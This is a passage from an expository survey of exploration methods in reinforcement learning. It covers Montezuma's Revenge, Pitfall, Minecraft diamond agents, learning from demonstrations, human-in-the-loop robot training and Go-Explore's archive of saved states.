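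Sticky actions also cause problems for bonuses based on predicting what happens next. Burda and colleagues tested an agent that received a bonus whenever it failed to predict the next screen. It scored 400, the value of the first key and one door. The agent had learned to move back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions meant it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after an imagined agent that watches static forever because it can never predict the next image.

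BYOL-Explore, a stronger method of this kind, had the same problem. Without sticky actions, an agent trained only on its bonus scored 5,147 points, slightly above the human average. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports 2,306 for random network distillation under the same conditions. But when Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues added sticky actions in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), BYOL-Explore made almost no progress on its bonus alone.

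Their solution, BYOL-Hindsight, separates outcomes the agent could not have predicted from those it has not yet learned to predict. They compare it to a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but someone who knows the rules can explain it afterwards, since the die must have shown another number. BYOL-Hindsight gives its prediction network a summary of the unpredictable part of what happened and rewards the agent only for the prediction error that remains. Training penalises the summary for containing anything the agent could have predicted from its state and action, since otherwise the summary could include the whole outcome. With sticky actions, the agent explored most of the rooms and scored about 14,500. The repeat probability appears to have been 0.1 rather than the usual 0.25, which would make this an easier test than the one used for random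 network distillation.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, an agent intended to do well on every game. MEME learns a family of policies that give different weights to the exploration bonus and discount future rewards at different rates, and a controller chooses among them based on their scores. It beat the human average on all 57 standard Atari games within 390 million frames, while its predecessor, Agent57, had needed 78 billion. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were among the last games in which MEME passed the human average. It scored 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge. The main experiments ran for a billion frames without sticky actions, but a separate set with them gave similar results.

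| Year | Agent | Score | Training frames | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | 200 million | no |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | 100 million | 0.25 |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | 0.25 |
| 2018 | Contingency-aware exploration | 11,618 | 2 billion | 0.25 |
| 2022 | MEME | 9,429 | 1 billion | not in the main experiments |
| 2022 | BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | 3 million network updates | about 0.1 |

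Between 2016 and 2018, the average more than doubled, but the number of frames grew nearly twentyfold, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from better exploration. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) still regard the best bonus methods as limited on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, especially with added randomness. Agents that can restore saved states have scored much higher, and Wayfarer made some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge without that ability.

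### What one game could not show

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues (2020) tested whether exploration bonuses help more generally. They added different bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and compared them under the same conditions on Montezuma's Revenge, other hard exploration games and the full set of Atari games. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain over epsilon-greedy across the wider set. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than epsilon-greedy on games that are easy to explore. Extending training from 200 million frames to a billion did not help on the hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggested that changes to the agents' networks might explain recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge better than improved exploration.

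The 2016 pseudo-count results already showed signs of this. Bellemare and colleagues ran A3C with and without the bonus on 60 games, with DQN as a third agent. With random action repeats, A3C had the best score in 26 games without the bonus and in 24 with it. The bonus raised the average score in Kangaroo from 47 to 5,476 but lowered the average in H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077. Some other measures favoured the bonus. For example, A3C failed to clearly beat random play in 15 games without it and in 10 with it.

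Montezuma's Revenge suits exploration bonuses unusually well. New rooms look different from old ones, and to reach them the agent usually has to survive traps, collect keys and open doors. An agent that looks for unfamiliar screens therefore also tends to progress through the game. The same bonus distracts the agent in games where the best strategy is to repeat something that earns reward. Researchers who choose between methods by their scores on Montezuma's Revenge will tend to favour those that rely on this match between novelty and progress.

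MEME shows that an agent with a bonus can do well across all the games, perhaps because it can choose policies that give the bonus little weight. But Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Skiing. Their main ablations kept the bonus, so they do not show how much it contributed.

### Pitfall

Pitfall, an Atari game about a treasure hunter in a jungle, is harder to explore than Montezuma's Revenge. Its 255 rooms contain only 32 positive rewards, while rolling logs and holes in the ground take away small numbers of points. An agent that moves around without finding treasure therefore scores below the zero it would get by standing still. As in Deep Sea, the agent learns from early experience to avoid the only behaviour that could lead to a large reward.

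The scores fit this explanation. Burda and colleagues report 0 for PPO and −3 for random network distillation, compared with a human average of 6,464. In the 2016 experiments with random action repeats, A3C averaged −9 without the pseudo-count bonus and −156 with it. The bonus presumably made the agent move around more, so it lost more points and didn't find treasure often enough to make up for them.

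In Pitfall!, each treasure is worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points, so finding one would outweigh many accidents. Many agents cannot learn this because they clip rewards, which makes the penalty for hitting a log the same size as the reward for finding a diamond ring.

Pitfall also gives the agent fewer intermediate goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, the key and door in the first room give rewards that ordinary agents eventually learn to collect. An agent in Pitfall may have to cross many rooms before it earns any positive reward. Finding new rooms is also weaker evidence of progress in Pitfall, because most contain nothing of value.

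### From fixed rooms to unfamiliar games

Sticky actions change the timing of Montezuma's Revenge, but the key and the doors are in the same places in every game, so an agent can spend billions of frames learning a single layout. Later benchmarks vary the environment itself.

NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that researchers turned into a learning environment in 2020, generates a new dungeon each time. The agent has to learn rules that apply across dungeons, such as which monsters are dangerous and what objects do, and its character has only one life. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports that a neural network playing one type of character scored more than 10,000, about twice the previous best. The network was first trained on recorded games. Reinforcement learning could then make it forget how to play the deeper parts of the dungeon,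 because it rarely reached them at first and so did not practise them. The paper also studies this forgetting in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to pass through early rooms before it can use what it knows about later ones.

Craftax, which Michael Matthews and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines NetHack-like dungeons with gathering materials and making tools. An agent can complete a billion steps on a single graphics processor in under an hour, so researchers can repeat long experiments quickly. PPO reached about 90% of the best possible reward on a simpler version, but when Matthews and colleagues tested exploration methods on the full game, those methods made little progress. Rewards for many small achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, help the agent get started, but later achievements depend on long chains of earlier steps.

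ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, also hides the rules and the goal. The agent knows which actions are available but not what they do, and later levels can introduce new objects and rules. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent cannot succeed by trying things billions of times. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) gave their system at most 2,000 actions per game. Random network distillation used about 490 million decisions to learn Montezuma's Revenge, although it started without a language model's general knowledge.

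On its own, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the 25 public games. With OPINE-World, which uses the model to write and test a program that simulates each game, it scored 78.4% and completed 20 of them. OPINE-World checks the program against all observations so far and has the model correct the program when a prediction fails. It then uses the program to plan a route to the inferred goal.

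OPINE-World decides what to explore by keeping counts, but it counts the effects of an action on a type of object instead of visits to a screen. Suppose a game has several doors and the agent has tried to open them eight times. If *m* different effects are possible and effect *e* has occurred $C(e)$ times in *n* trials, the system estimates its probability as

$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}$$

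It then measures how uncertain this estimate is on a scale from 0 to 1. With two possible effects, the uncertainty is 1 before the first attempt. If the doors stay shut in all eight attempts, it falls to 0.47. If four doors open and four stay shut, it remains at 1. In a game without randomness, mixed results mean that the system has left out a relevant condition, such as whether the agent was carrying a key, so it searches for a difference that explains them. Because every door contributes to the same count, the agent does not have to investigate each one separately.

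Without exploration guided by uncertainty, the system's score fell by 20 points, to about 58%, so most of the improvement over the language model alone came from the rest of the system. On July 25, 2026, the only entry on the community leaderboard that scored higher than the full system was NVIDIA's NOOA, with 85.1%. NOOA used GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 4.6 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 when each model played on its own.

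## Learning from demonstrations: Montezuma's Revenge and the Minecraft diamond

A recording of someone playing well provides a sequence of actions that leads to rewards, which an agent would otherwise have to find by exploring. The agent can start episodes from states in the recording, train on the recorded actions, or receive a reward for following the same route. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents that learned from recordings scored far higher than agents with exploration bonuses. Similar methods now take a few hours to train robots to assemble parts.

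### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen recorded a single game of Montezuma's Revenge that lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points. They were novices, so they used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Their *backward algorithm* trains an agent from the end of the recording towards the beginning:

1. Restore the game to a moment near the end of the recording.
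2. Let the agent play on from there many times, and train it with PPO on the game's own score.
3. Count an attempt as a success if the agent scores at least as much as the demonstrator did from that point on.
4. Once at least 20% of attempts succeed, move the starting point slightly earlier.
5. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

To learn to fetch the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of it, where one jump is enough. Next it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. The agent can play differently from the demonstrator because the recording mainly supplies starting positions and scores to match.

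Random play gets this key about once in 5,000 attempts, as if it had to pass five stages with a 1 in 5.5 chance each. An agent that starts just before the last stage needs about 5.5 attempts. If it masters that stage and then starts one stage earlier, it needs about 5.5 more. All five stages take about 28 attempts. A route with 20 such stages takes about 110 attempts this way, compared with $5.5^{20}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$, if every attempt starts from the beginning.

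Real training takes much longer, because an agent does not master a stage after one success. Errors also compound. With 20 stages still to play, an agent that completes each one 90% of the time gets through all of them in only 12% of attempts. To reach the 20% threshold, it must complete each stage about 92% of the time. For this reason, Salimans and Chen had to tune the agent's randomness carefully. The agent needed enough randomness to keep discovering better actions, but not so much that its mistakes kept it from matching the demonstrator's score.

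On a two-action combination lock, the number of steps an ordinary policy-gradient agent needed grew exponentially with the lock's length *N*. With the backward algorithm it grew as $N^2$, since there are *N* starting points and each attempt takes at most *N* steps. For a 100-step lock, one successful attempt from every starting point takes 5,050 steps in total.

Resets alone would not guarantee this. They do not help in the binary tree, where the agent cannot tell which states lead to the reward. A demonstration shows which states do. It also makes credit assignment easier, because the agent has already learned what to do from the previous starting point onward, so a failure probably comes from the few decisions added before that point.

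The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and once waited long enough for a key to reappear, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 GPUs (graphics processors), so they could not repeat it to see how reliable the result was. Making 1% of the agent's decisions random cut its average score to 8,400, even lower than with sticky actions.

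The algorithm needs an environment that can return to any moment in the recording, which is easy for an emulator and usually impossible for a physical robot. It also failed on Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked all the way back to the start of the recording. They suspect these games are harder to make out in the small, low-resolution images the agent receives.

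Salimans and Chen got no benefit from a demonstration unless they moved the starting point gradually backwards from its end. Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea had started Atari agents from human checkpoints in 2016, but they did not work backwards in this way. Go-Explore later applied the backward algorithm to successful runs it had found by itself. Researchers have trained language models similarly by starting them from partly finished solutions.

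### Training on recorded moves

An agent that cannot reset its environment can still learn from the recorded moves. Q-learning suits this well because it can learn from actions that someone else chose. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DQfD, which trains first on human games alone, then on a mix of those games and its own experience. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that when its fixed-size memory is full, DQfD discards the agent's oldest experience but keeps all the human moves.

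Adding human moves to the memory is not enough, because they show what happened after the expert's actions and nothing about the alternatives. The network may assign a high value to an action the expert never took. DQfD therefore adds a penalty for each demonstrated state:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action. The margin $m(a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive number for every other action. Suppose the margin is 0.8, the expert's action has an estimated value of 0.5, and the best alternative has 0.6. The penalty is then $(0.6 + 0.8) - 0.5 = 0.9$, and it falls to zero only when the value of the expert's action exceeds that of every alternative by at least 0.8.

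DQfD did better than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games during the first million steps. The other agent needed 82 million steps on average to catch up. Using demonstrations only to fill the memory, or only for the initial training, helped less and sometimes did harm.

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) presents R2D3, which keeps the demonstrations in a separate memory. The demo ratio sets the proportion of each training batch drawn from that memory, so a ratio of one quarter would put about 16 expert sequences in a batch of 64. R2D3 is meant for tasks whose starting conditions vary too widely for memorising one route to help.

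### Rewarding the agent for matching YouTube footage

Most recordings of games on the internet do not include the player's button presses. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018), Yusuf Aytar and colleagues developed a method that works without them. The videos differed in colour, resolution and timing, so they first trained a network to represent game screens in a way that ignored these differences. One training task was to estimate how far apart in time two frames of a video were, which requires detecting things that change as the player progresses. A second task was to estimate the time between a frame and a snippet of sound.

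They then chose one video, placed checkpoints along it, and rewarded the agent when the network's description of its screen matched that of the next checkpoint. This replaces a sparse reward with a frequent one for progress along the player's route. The agent exceeded the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, even without the game's own reward.

| Method | What it takes from the demonstration | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
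|---|---|---|
| DQfD | moves and rewards | 4,740 |
| Ape-X DQfD, a larger version with many parallel players | moves and rewards | 29,384 |
| YouTube checkpoints | footage only | 41,098 |
| Backward algorithm | saved game states and scores | 74,500 |

These scores come from games without sticky actions, and the methods used different demonstrations and added different amounts of randomness to the agent's play, so the ranking is only approximate.

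### The Minecraft diamond with human video

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, Minecraft generates a new world each time, so an agent has to learn skills that work in any world rather than follow a recorded route. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, find iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

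In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) taught an agent to play Minecraft from online videos. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from the video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can use later frames as well as earlier ones. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Baker and colleagues then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network on the labeled video to imitate the players.

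The model trained by imitation alone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. But this was a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues trained the model further on videos of the early game, then let it practise for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. It received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items.

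The final agent found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%.

An agent that began with random behaviour earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. Even when the player is facing a tree, getting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent that attacked with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ tries. People who play Minecraft hold the attack button down, and the pretrained model had learned to do the same.

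What the agent could learn through practice depended on the amount of pretraining. Without the extra early-game videos, it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron, probably because the pretrained model was too unlikely to try it. Practice could also erase skills before they became useful. Baker and colleagues prevented this by penalising the agent for moving too far from the pretrained model's behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent forgot later skills while learning to chop wood and did not get beyond crafting tables.

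### The diamond without human data

DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without recordings of human play. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will respond to the agent's actions, and improves its policy on short sequences that this model generates. The agent can therefore learn a lot from each stretch of real play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it ten times, and every run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO found none. Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

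| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | about 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours of recorded play | none |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for 9 days, for pretraining alone | 1 GPU for 9 days |
| Practice in the game | about 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| Controls | ordinary mouse and keyboard | 25 simplified actions |
| Reward | for each item up to the diamond pickaxe | +1 for each of 12 items up to the diamond |
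| Episodes with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of human data, because DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. Its simplified controls gave DreamerV3 some of the help with exploration that VPT got from human video. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in Nature in 2025, explains that DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while VPT had to drag objects around a menu. The experimenters also made blocks break within a few steps. At normal speed, breaking a block can take 400 steps, and an agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would hold the right button that long with a probability of about $10^{-560}$. If three steps are enough, the probability is 1 in 15,625.

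Both agents also received rewards for intermediate items, not just the diamond. Like the breadcrumbs in Dann and colleagues' grid, these rewards break a long search into shorter ones. Suppose each of the 12 items takes about 100 attempts to discover once the agent has the previous one. With a reward for each item, the agent needs on the order of 1,200 attempts, but with a reward only for the diamond, it might need $100^{12}$, or $10^{24}$. DreamerV3 received each reward only once per episode, so it could not keep earning rewards by chopping wood.

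DreamerV3's score on Montezuma's Revenge suggests that the milestones in Minecraft mattered a lot. DreamerV3 had no special method for finding distant rewards, and with the same settings it averaged 1,852 points after 200 million frames, less than PPO's 2,368 and well below the human average. In Minecraft, an agent could stumble on the first few items by chance, and each item made the next one easier to reach.

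Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), trained a later version, Dreamer 4, using only recordings of human play, and had it practise inside its world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. During the test, the designers still supplied the order of the steps through a series of prompts specifying which intermediate item to pursue next.

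### How people explore an unfamiliar game

People rarely need millions of attempts to learn a game, but they start with prior knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on it. They built a small game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Players could use the arrow keys but weren't told the goal.

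The experimenters then changed how the game looked without changing its layout or the shortest route to the door. They also made a version in which ladders worked differently. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
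| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, for example enemies look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. With all visual cues masked, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because many people gave up even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

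The masked versions might have been harder to see, so the experimenters tested a reinforcement learning agent with an exploration bonus on a smaller game. The agent needed about 4 million actions on the original version, while people needed about 3,000. Hiding the objects, their meaning or the places where a player can walk and climb made no significant difference. The agent took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built to treat similar patterns similarly.

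This supports the view that people explore efficiently because they can guess what is worth trying. An agent can pick up some of those guesses from a demonstration. But the guesses can be wrong. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

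### Robots with a few demonstrations and a reward for success

A robot cannot practise for billions of steps, and nobody can restore a half-assembled shelf to an earlier state at the press of a button. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the amount of practice by combining demonstrations with live corrections. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

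1. A person moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a classifier that recognises a completed task.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, with a reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise. In tasks that involve grasping, there is also a small penalty for using the gripper.
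4. The person watches and takes over briefly when the robot gets stuck. As the robot improves, the person steps in less often.

Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from the robot's practice. The robot learned most tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours and succeeded in all 100 test trials of each one. Imitation learning with a similar amount of human help had an average success rate of about 50%.

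| Task | Training time (hours) | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a computer | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the tests took place in the same setting as the training. The robot also became faster than the imitation policies, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. The discount made earlier success worth more, so training favored working faster than the human.

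Luo and colleagues examined what the human help contributed by comparing several methods on three of the tasks. Apart from HIL-SERL, the methods that used human data had 200 demonstrations but no live corrections:

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human help during practice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| DAPG, which keeps the robot's actions close to the demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
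| Residual RL, which learns adjustments to an imitation policy | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| IBRL, which combines an imitation policy with a learned one | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| HIL-SERL without corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues think the rival methods did worse because they rely too heavily on imitation, which works poorly on precise tasks. This may explain the results for DAPG and Residual RL. But without corrections, HIL-SERL did no better overall than IBRL, so human corrections accounted for much of its advantage. For the two fast-moving tasks, flipping and Jenga, demonstrations were enough without corrections.

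Atari agents similarly depend on the demonstrator. DQfD can improve through practice, but it beat the best human demonstration in only 14 of 42 games. The backward algorithm scored 74,500 points, slightly more than its demonstrator, while the human record is above 1.2 million. An agent that has found one good route is unlikely to find a very different one unless it keeps exploring.

Later robot systems still combine demonstrations, corrections and practice. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and changes how the robot learns from the corrections. Other systems start from a robot model already trained on many tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) names ConRFT, which combines imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses corrections to steer such a model away from poor movements. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*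 discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones, because value estimates can be unreliable when the reward is sparse. This avoids one source of instability, but the robot learns nothing directly from its failures.

All these methods are limited by the human time they require. With HIL-SERL, someone has to collect examples, supervise the practice and sometimes put the objects back after each attempt, and training starts from scratch for every new task. Luo and colleagues did not test it in cluttered, changing surroundings and do not know whether it would work on much longer tasks. To assemble an IKEA shelf, they trained three policies separately and joined them with scripted movements.

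## Go-Explore: storing states and returning to them

The backward algorithm needs a successful run to start from. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, finds such runs without a human player. It saves the game whenever it reaches a new kind of situation and begins each round of exploration by returning to one of its saved positions. It has achieved some of the highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge, though people have disagreed about whether saving and restoring the game is a fair way to get them.

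### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore was motivated by a problem with exploration bonuses. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes a hypothetical agent that starts between the entrances of two mazes. A bonus for new places draws it into the west maze, and it explores about half. Then a few random moves take it into the east maze, where everything is also new, and it stays there until it has seen the whole maze.

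The only bonus left is in the far half of the west maze. To collect it, the agent would have to cross the near half, which it has already explored and which no longer offers a bonus. Its network has also probably forgotten the route while learning the other maze. Lehman and colleagues call this *detachment*. Gradually restoring old bonuses might not help, because the agent could keep forgetting one maze while relearning the other.

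The full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), also describes *derailment*, in which an agent's own random actions keep it from returning to a distant place it has already reached. Suppose the edge of the explored area is 100 decisions from the start, and one wrong action ruins the attempt. An agent that takes a wrong action 10% of the time gets there about once in 38,000 attempts. At 1%, it gets there in 37% of attempts but hardly explores when it arrives. Starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it during training has the same drawback, because little randomness is left by the time the agent first reaches the distant place.

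Ideally, a policy would act confidently in familiar states and randomly in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that neural networks will learn this by themselves, because they are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Go-Explore therefore separates returning from exploring. It first returns to a stored state with as little randomness as possible, then starts to explore.

### Turning screens into cells

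An Atari game can show far too many different screens to save them all, so Go-Explore groups similar screens into *cells* and keeps one saved position for each. The simplest way to define a cell is to shrink the picture. The 2018 version reduced each 160-by-210-pixel screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 blocks with eight levels of brightness, so each block covers about 15 by 26 pixels. The small image usually stays the same when the explorer moves a pixel or two, but it changes when the explorer crosses the room.

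The 2021 version converts the brightness *p* of each block, a number from 0 to 255, to $\lfloor d\,p/255 \rfloor$, where *d* sets the number of levels. With *d* = 8, brightnesses of 200 and 210 both become 6, while 190 becomes 5. Two screens belong to the same cell if they match in every block.

If the cells are too fine, almost every screen gets its own cell and the archive fills up with near-duplicates. If they are too coarse, the explorer can cross a whole room without the algorithm registering anything new. Ecoffet and colleagues let the program choose the width, height and number of brightness levels for each game, and revise them as it discovers new screens. It tries different settings on a sample of recent screens and picks the one with the highest value of

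$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\left|\,n/T - 1\,\right| + 1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of cells that the setting produces, and *T* is the target number, a fixed fraction of the sample size. *H* measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells. It is the entropy of that distribution divided by the highest entropy possible with *n* cells, so it is 1 if every cell holds the same number of screens.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 screens and the target is 100 cells. A setting that produces 100 equally full cells scores the maximum of 1, and one that produces 400 equally full cells scores 0.5. A setting that puts 901 screens in one cell and one screen in each of 99 others also produces 100 cells, but it scores only 0.17 because it doesn't distinguish most of the screens from one another.

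### How the archive grows

The archive starts with a single cell, the beginning of the game. Go-Explore then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell at random, with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where *C* is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that visited it.
2. Restore the game to the position saved for that cell.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the explorer tends to keep going in one direction.
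4. Save a position for every new cell. For a cell already in the archive, replace the saved position if the new route to it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

No neural network takes part in this search. Consider a small game with four cells in a row, A to D, and a coin worth 100 points in D. For simplicity, count the cell where a round starts as visited. The first three rounds might go like this:

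| Round | Starts from | What random play does | Change to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Reaches B after 5 steps and C after 12 | Saves B and C |
| 2 | B | Reaches C after 3 more steps | Replaces the 12-step route to C with one of 8 steps |
| 3 | C | Reaches D after 6 more steps, takes the coin, and is back in C after another 6 | Saves D with 100 points, and replaces C's position with the one that has the coin |

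Three rounds have now visited C, two have visited B, and one each has visited A and D. The weights are 0.71 for A, 0.58 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.71 for D, so the next round has a 28% chance of starting from D. The preference for new cells becomes stronger as the search goes on. After 99 visits to A, its weight is 0.1, and the search is seven times as likely to start from a cell with one visit as from A.

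The half-explored west maze would stay in such an archive however long the search spent in the east maze, and the search would keep returning to the west one. Restoring a saved position also makes derailment impossible, because the agent takes no actions on the way back.

After the third round, the archive no longer contains a position in C without the coin. That is harmless here, but if the 100 points had come from using the only key on the wrong door, the search would have replaced a useful position with a worse one. Including the keys the explorer holds in the definition of a cell avoids this, because the two positions then belong to different cells.

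### Scores with sticky actions

The search produces lists of actions that work only if the game plays out exactly the same way each time. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, *robustification*, which trains a neural network with the backward algorithm, using runs from the search in place of human demonstrations. In the 2021 experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions during this phase and in the final tests. They trained each Atari policy on runs from ten separate searches because a single run had proved unreliable.

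They also tested cells that use knowledge of the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, such a cell consists of the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held. Short hand-written programs read these from the screen. For Pitfall, the cell consists of the room and position.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent with sticky actions | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
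| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge, returning by policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Without game knowledge, Go-Explore beat the average human in all 11 difficult games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose. For most games, training took ten searches of 2 billion frames each and 10 billion frames of robustification. This total of 30 billion frames is about 15 times as many as random network distillation used on Montezuma's Revenge.

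The score of 1.7 million points is above the human record of 1.2 million, but it overstates how much the algorithm explored, because the search only went as far as the end of level 3. Levels after the third are nearly identical, and the trained policy earned the rest of its points by applying what it had learned to them, until it reached the limit of 400,000 frames per game. Without that limit, one agent often passed 40 million points.

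Besides coordinates, the game knowledge included rules for choosing where to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search favoured positions with the most keys and those with unexplored space to the left or right. A cell's weight fell tenfold for each level it was behind the furthest one reached. These rules encode what counts as progress in this game, and Ecoffet and colleagues found that considering neighbouring cells greatly improved the results. No such rule helped much on Pitfall.

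In Pitfall, how well Go-Explore explored depended heavily on how its cells were defined. In 2018, with shrunken screens as cells, the search found 22 rooms and no treasure. Lehman and colleagues think this was because many Pitfall rooms look the same, so the archive treated different places as the same cell. With the room number added to the cells, the search found all 255 rooms.

In Skiing, Go-Explore scored −3,660, better than the human average and close to C-DQN's −3,697. The game's late penalty is less of a problem for Go-Explore because it ranks whole runs by their final score. Robustification then used a discount of 0.999. By the earlier calculation, stalling gives a higher return at that discount only if the expected number of missed gates is at least 14. Ecoffet and colleagues also started training near the end of good runs and scaled the rewards instead of clipping them.

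### The robot and the shelves

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. The arm had received no reward in a billion frames of PPO training. There were four possible shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and Go-Explore was run 50 times for each shelf. A cell recorded the gripper's position to the nearest half metre, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the right shelf. For the shelves with doors, it also recorded the positions of the door and latch.

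The search used 20 million frames per run and found a way to put the object on every shelf. In some solutions the robot threw the object in, while in others it set it down gently. In 198 of the 200 runs, robustification then produced a policy whose success rate stayed above 98.5%.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared this with a PPO agent that received an exploration bonus based on the same cells. The PPO agent found no reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 of the runs they examined, the arm grasped the object at least once, but in 18 of them it grasped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it. Grasping was so rare that it carried one of the largest bonuses, but the agent still could not repeat it reliably.

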